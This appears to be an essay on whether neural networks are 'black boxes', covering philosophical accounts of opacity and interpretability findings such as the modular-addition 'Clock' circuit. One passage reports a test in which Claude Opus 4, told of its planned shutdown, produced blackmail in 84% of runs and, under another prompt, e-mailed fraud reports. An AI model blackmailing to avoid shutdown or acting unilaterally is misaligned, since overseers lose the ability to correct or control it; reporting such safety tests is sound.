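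Belrose did not dispute the first statement. She wrote that no complete description of a large language model would be intuitive, because it is too complex to fit in anyone's head at once, and that people can at best interpret selected components. She and her critics still disagreed about how much this matters for safety.

Her usage is normal among software testers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on AI audits, uses "black-box access" to mean that auditors can only send queries and observe outputs. With white-box access, they also get the weights, activations and gradients, which lets them attack the system more effectively, fine-tune it and interpret it more thoroughly. In this sense, a company can turn a black box into a white one by handing over a file, but the auditors still have to interpret the file.

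### Knowing the mathematics

In a post for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin Hill responds to Matt Welsh's claim that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill asks what such understanding would consist of. Hill sees no reason to expect a network that recognises dogs to contain units for wet noses, ears and fur, though people who look inside one are puzzled not to find them. People may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of their heads without being able to say so, and earlier Western societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm. Hill calls deep learning a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box" whose results do not fit familiar concepts.

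This is a good reason not to treat every unlabelled unit as a mystery. But Boge describes much the same situation under the name "what-opacity", and he regards it as a serious problem. Suppose a network has learned to recognise dogs partly by the grass behind them. Hill mentions that image recognition is full of such spurious associations, but someone who knew only the mathematics of deep learning could not tell whether this network had learned one, or how it would classify a dog on a beach.

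Hill's argument is also weaker for language models. In some systems, arithmetically combining the vectors for "king", "male" and "female" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Hill finds this unsurprising because the data came from people. By the same reasoning, a model trained on human text might well contain some features that people would recognise.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, accuses the AI industry of cultivating mystery. His main example is a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The prompt included e-mails showing that an engineer planned to shut the system down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. Blackmail appeared in 84% of the resulting texts, and journalists reminded readers that such models are black boxes. Salvaggio replies that the testers left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting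 the shutdown, and that it produced text to suit the scenario, as it would if asked for a story. When another prompt told it to "act boldly" in the service of values such as integrity, it wrote e-mails reporting supposed fraud in a drug trial.

Salvaggio calls a model an impenetrable cluster of numerical values, and he agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people do not understand its inner workings. But he considers it a myth that the unexplained part contains moral reasoning or some new kind of intelligence. He thinks the myth is good for business, because without the awe it inspires, a lack of control would just make the product shoddy.

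He also calls today's models "uneditable", which sounds like the opposite of Belrose's claim. Both have a point, since anyone with the file can change the weights, but it is hard to make a change that has only the intended effect, as the stray 1.4 in the two-unit network illustrates. Still, "uneditable" seems too strong, since Meng and others changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower.

Salvaggio replaces the mystery with the rule of thumb that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in the model's text. This rule has some predictive value, as McCoy and others showed by testing GPT-4 with common and uncommon answers. But it is less useful for the blackmail test. "Text that suits the scenario" fits both the blackmail and the fraud report after the fact, but it doesn't explain why the figure was 84% and not 40%, or predict what would have happened if the engineer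 had been faithful. Developers also fine-tune models in ways that change how often they produce different kinds of text, so the frequencies in the original data are an unreliable guide to ChatGPT's answers.

His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Companies could publish their training data, their criteria for choosing it, and the system prompt, the standing instruction they add to users' requests. They already know these things, so withholding them is a policy decision. In Müller's terms this is shallow opacity, and ending it would not reveal the learned algorithm.

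The argument that theory has made networks less opaque is much more mathematical. *Deep neural networks are not opaque* bases it on a textbook by Roberts and Yaida (2021), *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which borrows methods from physics. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume instead of listing its atoms. Similarly, the book calculates the statistics of all the networks that could result from different random starting values, instead of following the weights of one network. The calculation starts with infinitely wide layers, which are much simpler to analyse, and then corrects for the finite width of real layers.

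The theory makes definite predictions. It specifies how the learning rate, the size of each training step, should differ between layers, and it predicts chaotic behavior in networks that are about as deep as they are wide. Related work writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × (width)^c,

and derives the exponent c mathematically. If c were −1, for example, a network ten times as wide would need a tenth of the learning rate. Developers can then find a good η₀ on a small, cheap network and use it for a large one. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report, the setting remains close to the best one provided both networks are wide enough. So this is real knowledge about a network that nobody has trained yet.

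A reader of the blog post asked whether anyone could tell from GPT-3's weights, if it wrongly stated that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, whether it was playing dumb or had learned the wrong answer. The reader did not see how the theory would help, and the post's author conceded that this might be right. The question concerns one fact in one network, while the statistics describe what networks of a given design tend to do across random starting values.

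Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden and that the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. But the theory they hope for would mostly describe "coarse aggregate statistics", and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's learned algorithm from its weights and internal activity.

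Their survey does include a result about individual models from Zhang and others (2024), who found that image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. Running one generator could therefore help someone predict what another will draw, but it would not explain how either generator produces its picture.

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) uses "white box" in yet another sense. It derives a transformer-like architecture from a mathematical objective for compressing data, with each layer performing one step of an algorithm that optimises this objective. The derivation explains what each layer is for, but training still determines what the network represents. The paper also reports that the trained network's internal representations are more interpretable than those of a standard image transformer,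 but this finding comes from experiments, not from the derivation.

### When there may be no short explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand those lines and teach them to students. They can also inspect anything in the trained network, including its millions of weights, but they write that neither they nor anyone they know understands how it tells a cat from a dog.

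They explain this by how far each task can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has such a list for Go. They count 100 possibilities for each of 800 moves, which gives 10^1600 reasonably probable games. Knowledge that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. A Go player who has learned any small set of rules would still improve considerably by learning the rest. A network that plays well has to reflect this complexity.

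Much of the knowledge needed to recognise objects is also arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network has to learn them from its data and store them in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects. They add that researchers cannot readily compress below about 100,000 parameters the networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and that people cannot understand even the compressed versions.

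On this view the gap is real but isn't a defect, because a missing explanation is a defect only if there is one to find. If a network's behavior depends on a vast number of separate facts, its weights may already be nearly as short a description as anyone could give, and asking for a summary of them would be like asking for a summary of a telephone directory. People can still understand how the network came about from its architecture, objective, learning rule and data sources. They need the same knowledge to build a different network, and a finished set of weights is not much use for that. The paper is mainly about the brain, and it recommends that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

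The comparison with a gas has the same weakness as the one with a glass of water, because a neural network's parts are not interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording add that a brain cell may carry effects from the animal's whole life. The units in a layer of an artificial network start out statistically alike because their weights are random, which helps the physicists' methods work, but training on a complicated world makes them differ.

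The telephone directory also shows a weakness in the argument. Nobody can shorten a directory much, but anyone can explain how to find a name alphabetically and read off the number. A network might similarly combine an enormous store of facts with a fairly simple way of retrieving them. Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns the length of a complete working model and does not rule this out. Explaining why such a network answered "rubber" to a question about balloons would then require the retrieval procedure and one stored fact, not everything it had learned about the other 29,999 categories.

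Researchers have found short descriptions of some trained weights, for example in small transformers that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Training can even shorten a network's solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time and then suddenly does well on new ones. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if the network had replaced a list of memorised examples with a general rule.

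A short description can also cover many parts. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated linear network of 5,000 units, with up to 25 million connections. Because the connections had a simple overall structure, the network's activity varied in only six dimensions.

These cases are consistent with the view of Lillicrap and Kording, who expect short descriptions where the task is simple, since adding on a clock face is more like tic-tac-toe than Go. The cases would refute only the stronger claim that no large or trained network has a short description. A harder test would be to find a short description of something a network learned from a complicated world and show that it predicts the network's behavior well. This could be possible for some of a language model's tasks but not others, since the same model may do arithmetic,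 which has short rules, and answer questions about balloons, a task that may have no short rules.

Even the shortest description may not be enlightening. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) imagines that P = NP, which would let computers quickly solve many search problems now thought to be hard. Computer scientists could then find the smallest possible circuit for planning a travelling salesman's route and have no idea why it worked. Ryan Williams replied that they could also find the shortest proof that it worked, though he conceded that the proof might be incomprehensible too.

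The recipe also gives only a partial understanding of the network. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can take in the training data as a whole, even if someone reads all of it aloud. Yet they also argue that the data supply most of the information in a trained network, so the part of the recipe that people understand leaves out most of that information. The recipe also does not always determine the algorithm, as the two solutions of the "exactly one" task showed. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* had already considered researchers who know a network's connections, learning rule and every training stimulus, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

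Calling the gap "no defect" also does not remove the need for an explanation. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how trained systems work as a whole, and they recommend using methods from the life sciences to gain that understanding. Amodei mentions laws that require some decisions to be explainable, and scientific models that predict DNA and protein data well without giving biologists much insight. If no short explanation exists, these needs will remain unmet, and the people who rely on such systems will be worse off even though nobody is at fault.

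AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of mechanistic interpretability research have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blames a flawed assumption underlying the research. But we would expect years of failure both if large networks have no short description and if they have one that is very hard to find. Lillicrap and Kording leave both possibilities open. They suggest that researchers start with artificial networks, where they have all the information and can run any experiment, and also look for ways to prove that finding such a description is impossible.

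## The view that opacity depends on who asks and what they ask

Belrose and her critics misunderstood each other partly because she was asking whether developers can change a network, while they were asking whether anyone can explain it. Some philosophers think such misunderstandings are inevitable, because "how opaque is it?" has no answer until somebody specifies who is asking and what they want to know. If so, there may be no single scale on which ChatGPT is a deeper black box than another system.

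### Rules, code and runs

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves aside secrecy and users' lack of training, and considers only the opacity that troubles people who know a system well. Borrowing from Marr's levels, she divides transparency into three forms:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings that algorithm about.
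- Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

A small image classifier illustrates all three. It receives a black-and-white image of three pixels by three, adds 1 for each black pixel in the middle column, subtracts 1 for each black pixel elsewhere, and outputs "bar" if the total is above 2. Anyone can see how the algorithm works and that only one of the 512 possible images, a black bar down the middle, will produce that output. The structure is just as clear, since it is obvious what each of the nine weights does. But if the scanner that supplies the images has swapped black and white, the classifier will reject a black bar, with a total of −6, and accept a white bar on a black page. Nobody could find out why from the rule or the code, because the fault occurs only in the run.

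For ChatGPT's developers the situation is nearly the reverse. They can have run transparency, because they can record the request, the weights, every activation and the random choice of each token. Users can't, since they don't even see the system prompt. The developers have only partial functional transparency, which for Creel covers both the training algorithm and the learned one, because they can state only the first. They know how the code carries out attention and the other operations, but they can't say how the weights carry out the learned algorithm, which nobody can state. A map of the components helps with ordinary software, but it would be of little use for a deep network, whose components are tiny, simple and very numerous.

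One form of transparency doesn't guarantee the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, corrupting its data even if the algorithm and the code are fully transparent.

Creel recommends that researchers seek whichever form of transparency serves their purpose. One of her examples is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's behavior around a single case. It might tell a doctor that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. She counts this as a type of functional transparency, but calls it an "ersatz explanation" and notes that the original system never builds such a list. This seems to stretch her definition, because the doctor learns which symptoms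 mattered for one patient but not which algorithm the system carries out.

She also extends "run transparency" to cover the training data. Google researchers repeatedly changed an image of random noise to make a network more likely to classify it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained arms as well as dumbbells, probably because the training photographs usually showed somebody lifting the dumbbell. In this wider sense, even ChatGPT's developers have only limited run transparency, because nobody can examine all the text that shaped its weights.

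### Different people, different questions

Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* starts from Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to a knower, and adds that different people need to know different things. For example, a bank's system for estimating loan risk involves at least six kinds of people. Zednik assigns their "what" and "why" questions to Marr's computational level, their "how" questions to the algorithmic level, and their "where" questions to the implementation level.

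| Person | Question | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | What does the system do? | It takes a date of birth as YYYYMMDD and returns a number |
| Back-office employee | Why does this number matter? | 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse the loan? | The applicant's income was too low |
| Regulator | Why do some groups get high scores? | The system associates a foreign birthplace with risk |
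| Software engineer | How does it calculate the score? | It combines the data into learned categories |
| Hardware engineer | Where does it do this? | On a particular chip |

Here, a "why" question is about what in the world the system's behavior corresponds to, so answering it may require looking at the world rather than inside the system. In a well-known story, which Zednik calls probably apocryphal, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. The friendly ones had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, so the network was sorting the pictures by weather. Its users knew what it did with those pictures but were wrong about why.

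The same system can therefore be transparent to its developer but opaque to the person it assesses. The developer of a bank's lending system can inspect every variable, while the applicant receives only a refusal letter. The reverse can also happen. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, she may need no further explanation. But an engineer trying to correct the system may still not know that it has learned a category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy" and put her in it because she once fell for a Ponzi scheme.

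Researchers can sometimes answer a "how" question by comparing a network with possible algorithms. Hupkes and others (2018) studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time. A network could work out the inner bracket first, which gives −1 after it has read the 3. It could also keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, which gives 6 at the same point (5 − 2 is 3, and 3 + 3 is 6). Both methods give −1 for the whole sum. Hupkes and others trained a second network to read intermediate values from the first one's activations, and the values fitted the running total better. Zednik notes that this method does not provide a way to intervene on the network's behavior. Without an intervention, it is harder to show that the network uses the values.

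Work of this kind now features in the philosophical debate. Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025) cites Creel and Zednik alongside studies of how transformers add numbers and how GPT-2, an early language model, judges which of two numbers is greater.

Different people ask different questions, but the answers may depend on each other. The bank can check what it told the applicant by resubmitting her application with a higher income. But a regulator who wants to know whether a foreign birthplace could *ever* raise the score is asking about every possible applicant, and nobody can test them all. He may have to find out how the system works before he can answer a "why" question.

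### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can do this without understanding in detail how the model works.

Sullivan begins with factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A program can calculate it by keeping a running product, or by putting off the multiplications until it has broken the problem down to the factorial of 1. A programmer might have reasons to prefer one procedure. A climate scientist whose model needs a factorial doesn't have to know which one the computer uses, because the choice makes no difference to what the model implies about the climate. Sullivan calls the unknown part an "implementation black box".

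Her next example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he ran with two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, although a coin can be in a minority without moving. It doesn't matter whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer. But to learn why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that people have similar preferences about their neighbours and move because of them. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

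She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong and the network can help them understand why they should biopsy a particular mole.
- Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. Nobody knows why many of its predictors go with particular diseases, so it mainly suggests hypotheses to test.
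- A third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. But it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures, so it does little to support its creators' theory about hormones before birth.

Sullivan concludes that these networks differ in how much they teach people because of link uncertainty, not opacity. She makes an exception for cases when people know only a model's inputs and outputs and don't already understand the function it computes. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, since developers know how they trained and tested them, and can use heat maps to see which parts of an image affected a classification.

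Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that a network is not much like a factorial, whose one-line definition gives the right output for every input. No such definition exists for recognising handwritten digits. A standard collection has 70,000 labelled images, but there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of the same size. The function a trained network actually computes is too complicated to state. So the function itself is opaque, not just its implementation. In Creel's terms, the network lacks functional transparency. Schelling, by contrast, chose his model's rule and could reason about its consequences.

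According to Räz and Beisbart, heat maps don't fill the gap either. A heat map describes the network's behavior close to one image, and a very similar image may produce a different map. A good method should also produce different maps when researchers scramble a network's weights, but some popular methods failed this basic test.

Räz and Beisbart grant that an opaque network can predict well, reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses, which amounts to understanding in a weak sense. Explaining why something happens requires more. A network that predicts a disease may rely on a spurious correlation, in which case its success does not show what causes the disease. They think a general theory of why networks do well on new examples would help, but in 2022 they found no complete one. In one experiment, computer scientists randomly shuffled the labels on the training images, and the networks still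 learned to match every image to its label, although this was useless for new images. The result is puzzling because such networks can evidently memorise a whole training set, yet they learn something more general when the labels are correct.

Räz and Beisbart argue that link uncertainty cannot be neatly separated from uncertainty about the model, because finding out which features a network uses means finding out about the network. This is their reply to the objection that a spurious correlation is a case of link uncertainty, which Sullivan already says is a problem. Sullivan's own examples seem to support them. Deep Patient was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that, because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. This suggests that the network partly tracked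 doctors' decisions to order tests, which is a discovery about the model as well as about its link to the disease.

Comparing three equally opaque networks also cannot show that opacity is harmless. A farmer who gave the same amount of fertiliser to three fields with different rainfall would learn that rain matters, but would not learn whether fertiliser does. To test the effect of opacity, one would have to compare models that are equally well linked to the world but differ in how well they are understood.

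Sullivan is still right that scientists rarely need to know every weight. They may only need to know which features a model relies on, and for some questions not even that. But this claim is weaker than the one she draws from factorials, because explaining a disease sometimes requires first explaining part of the network.

### Inspecting a model and grasping it at once

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, places models on a single scale with three levels. Every computer model is *tractable*, meaning its operations are formally precise and computable. Some are also *intelligible*, meaning a trained person can inspect how they work. The simplest are *fathomable* as well, meaning a person can take in the whole model at once. A simple linear regression has all three properties. Long lists of rules and random forests are tractable and intelligible, but too big to be fathomable.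 Convolutional networks, support vector machines and human beings are only tractable.

Zerilli draws the important boundary between linear and nonlinear models. In the linear formula y = 3x1 − 2x2, increasing x1 by 1 adds 3 to the output, whatever x2 is. Nobody could keep a formula with a thousand such terms in mind, but anyone could still inspect each term separately. This doesn't work when the inputs interact. In the network for "exactly one input is 1", changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if x2 is 0 and lowers it if x2 is 1, so x1 has no fixed effect to inspect. Zerilli thinks that interactions among a huge number of inputs make deep networks opaque in a categorically different way from complicated linear models.

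But nonlinearity alone cannot make a model opaque, as Søgaard also argues. A reader can grasp the whole of that nonlinear two-unit network, and Zerilli himself classes random forests as intelligible, although they are also nonlinear. He does say that the most complex systems combine nonlinearity with extremely large numbers of features. His distinction between inspecting a model and grasping it all at once is still useful, because short-term memory limits what a person can grasp at once much more than what she can inspect.

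The ladder also doesn't settle which explanations are good enough. Zerilli is interested in whether an automated decision is justified, and he argues that people can often judge this from an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, provided it tracks what the system does. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer who assumes that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win can often narrow 20 or 30 legal moves to about four. The computer may be on the bottom rung and still be predictable enough for an opponent, but an engineer looking for a bug would need a different explanation.

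### Questions about the whole system

Kästner and Crook agree that opacity depends on a person's interests and knowledge, but they think researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from this. Most research on explainable AI uses what they call a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, developing a method for each kind of user and situation. For example, a rejected loan applicant can learn which change would have got her the loan. But even many such answers may not reveal how the system will behave in an untested situation.

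Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. When researchers stuck a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A heat map could highlight the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it more than on the apple. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew about these units, they could predict how CLIP would respond to other labels. A similar weakness in a system that scans luggage for weapons would be dangerous.

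To understand a system as a whole, Kästner and Crook would borrow methods from the life sciences, such as breaking a capacity into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform each one, and working out how those parts work together. They connect this with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, under which the people overseeing high-risk systems should "fully understand" those systems' capacities and limitations.

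The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than theirs. When the researchers explained CLIP's mistake with the apple, they understood one part of the model that affected its behavior across many images, but not the model as a whole. An applicant can be satisfied with an answer about her own loan. But a safety engineer cannot choose which situations the model will face, and nobody knows beforehand which part of it will matter, so the engineer has to look for weaknesses without a particular question in mind.

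### Can one system still be deeper than another?

One can compare two systems without a universal scale. Suppose a person writes down a list of questions before starting. For her and for that list, system A is a deeper black box than system B if she can answer about B everything that she can answer about A, and at least one thing more. Creel's three forms of transparency provide a short list:

| System | Which algorithm does it carry out? | How do its weights do this? | What happened on this run? |
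|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-pixel classifier with a full record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nine-pixel classifier with no record | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT with a full record, for its developers | No | No | Yes |

ChatGPT is a deeper black box than the classifier with a full record, because it does worse on two of the questions and no better on the others. Someone who cared about only one question might call it a tie, but no choice of questions from this list would reverse the ranking.

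The ranking no longer holds for the classifier that has no record, since each system is transparent on some questions where the other is opaque. Counting the answers does not settle which is more opaque, because the result depends on how the questions are divided. The classifier wins by two to one as the questions stand, but if the last question is split into three, about the input, the settings and the hardware, ChatGPT wins by three to two. An overall ranking requires deciding how much each question matters, and people with different purposes will decide differently. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity can conflict in the same way, because each has a different source.

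Rankings of opacity can also reverse from one person to another. One bank might use a secret five-line rule, while another uses a neural network but tells every applicant what she would have to change to get a loan. The first bank's system is more opaque to applicants, but its engineers understand it better than the second bank's engineers understand theirs. Part of this reversal comes from unequal access. Applicants would understand the rule at once if the first bank published it, whereas publishing the network's weights would help them very little. The degree reading of "deep black box" concerns how hard a system's reasoning is to understand, so a fair comparison requires people with the same access to ask the same question about how each system works.

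Greif distinguishes opacity as a property of AI systems from opacity as the situation of the people who face them, but the two can be connected. Suppose the shortest accurate account of how one network works takes ten pages, while another network's takes ten thousand. Readers differ in how much they can follow, but almost anyone who could follow the longer account could also follow the shorter one. The second network would then be the deeper black box for nearly everyone, even though opacity depends on the person.

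This assumes that the readers share the same concepts, which they may not. A mathematician might find a network that adds numbers on a clock face easier to explain than one that dates pottery by its style, and an archaeologist might find the opposite.

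## What knowing the architecture settles and what it leaves open

The puzzle about deep black boxes assumes that somebody knows the system's design. OpenAI's engineers know ChatGPT's design, but outsiders know only its outline, so ChatGPT is opaque to the public partly because OpenAI keeps the details secret.

### How much of ChatGPT's design is public

The T in GPT stands for "transformer", the models' general design. OpenAI published further details of GPT-3 in 2020, including the largest version's 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company confirmed that the model was also a transformer trained to predict the next token, but withheld its size, the rest of its architecture and how the training data was put together, citing competition and safety. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights and detailed design of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b,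 but not their training data.

Zubiaga (2024), in *Natural language processing in the era of large language models*, complains that there is no public information about how OpenAI implemented ChatGPT or what data it used. That claim is slightly too strong, but the secrecy does harm research. Someone who runs an experiment on ChatGPT cannot be sure that anybody else will get the same result later, or even on the same day. Some researchers have resorted to inferring which texts a model was trained on from its outputs, though its developer could simply publish a list.

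Zubiaga treats the lack of explanations for a model's outputs as a separate problem, caused by complexity. Publishing the model's design and weights would not solve it. Anyone has been able to download the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B since 2024, yet it was still a research finding in 2026 that the model works out which month is six months after August with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) credits this finding to Feucht and others. The published design would also have allowed a separate mechanism for the cycle of twelve months.

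### What a design fixes

Still, an engineer can learn a good deal from an architecture. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer small enough that six equations describe its whole design. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It has one block, with four attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side) and 512 hidden units in its feed-forward layer, for a total of roughly 226,000 weights.

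The equations specify every operation and its order, so an engineer can be certain of some things without looking at the weights. For example, the network does exactly as much arithmetic for 1 + 1 as for 56 + 98. Information moves between tokens only in the attention layer, and the network produces its answer at the equals sign. The two numbers therefore cannot influence each other before the attention layer, and any procedure for adding them has to start there.

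Researchers can check such predictions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees (branching diagrams like a family tree). The input lists each link as a pair of tokens, first the upper node and then the lower one. Because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, the vector for the upper node cannot contain the identity of the lower node that follows it, while the vector for the lower node can contain both identities. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a simple model, called a probe, to read the complete link from each vector after the first layer. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the lower nodes and 0.19 on the upper ones. The architecture was enough to rule out finding the complete link in the upper node's vector, but it took an experiment to find out that the network stored it in the lower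 node's vector.

A fixed number of layers also limits what a transformer can compute before it outputs a token. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved that, in one pass, a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, however long the input is. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is right, any such transformer will wrongly evaluate some long nested formulas of "and", "or" and "not". The limit applies to a single pass, so a model that writes intermediate text and reads it back can compute more.

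However, it's easy to infer too much from the number of layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network receives a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node tree, a starting point at the top and a goal at the bottom, and has to output the path between them. To choose the right branch at the top, it works backwards from the goal. The first layer combines the two ends of each link. In each later layer, the attention head finds the link that leads down to the current node and copies the node above it, which moves the search up one level, so the network can take at most five steps back from the goal.

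To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the head only conveys which node is there, the swap should not hurt performance, and the network did perform nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps. It handled longer paths by running several searches at once from different nodes, storing the results at other token positions, and then joining them. When this was not enough, it used a rough rule about which nodes were dead ends. The network found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

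The architecture limits which procedures are possible, and training determines which of them the network uses. Someone who knew only that the network had six layers might guess that it could manage at most five steps. That limit applies to a single search, but the network as a whole can exceed it. The search also begins at the goal, though nothing in the design requires it to.

### Addition on a circle

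Nanda and colleagues' network is the best-known case in which researchers have worked out which algorithm a model learned in training. It was trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2 because 14 − 12 = 2.

The network does not count to 14 and subtract. It turns numbers into angles, adds the angles, and picks the number whose angle matches the result. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, this works as follows:

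1. The number 9 becomes 270° and the number 5 becomes 150°.
2. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more.
3. The hour at 60° is 2.

A transformer stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles in this form, it needs identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

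For 270°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150°, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The two results are the cosine and sine of 60°. The attention and feed-forward layers carry out this step together.

The last step is to give every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer is 0° away and scores 1. But its neighbours, 1 and 3, are only 30° away and score 0.87, so the lead is small. With 113 numbers on the circle the lead would be about 0.0015. The network gets around this by using several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, and adding up the scores. Suppose the clock has a second hand of this kind that moves 150° per hour instead of 30°:

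| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads its nearest rival by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five such speeds.

The researchers first suspected something like this because nearly everything inside the network went up and down periodically as the inputs changed. That alone would not have proved much, so they also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from a short trigonometric formula. The network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five speeds from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those speeds lowered its loss by 70%. Removing parts in this way is a good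 test because the explanation predicts which parts of the network matter and which are noise.

None of this, including the circles, appears in the six equations. The network's roughly 226,000 weights can also be described in a few lines of trigonometry. Finding that description took a great deal of manual work, though, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

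Like other networks that show grokking, this one used two algorithms at different times, first memorising its examples and then applying a general rule. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. To see when it stopped relying on memory, they deleted the five speeds from its scores and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. From about the 1,400th to the 9,400th pass through the data, the deletion did more and more damage, which showed that the network increasingly depended on the circles. Its loss hardly changed during this time on either the training pairs or new ones. It suddenly succeeded on new pairs only afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers. An engineer who knew the architecture but watched only the performance would have missed the change until it was nearly complete.

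### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn another way to do modular addition. They called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock, and compared two transformers that add numbers from 0 to 58. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed so that it always gave both numbers equal weight.

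According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard transformer uses the Clock and the one with fixed attention uses the Pizza. The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7, the midpoint between 11 and 3 is in the direction of 1, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is 1. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the straight line from 1 to 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the areas around these lines form slices of the circle. The network gets the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

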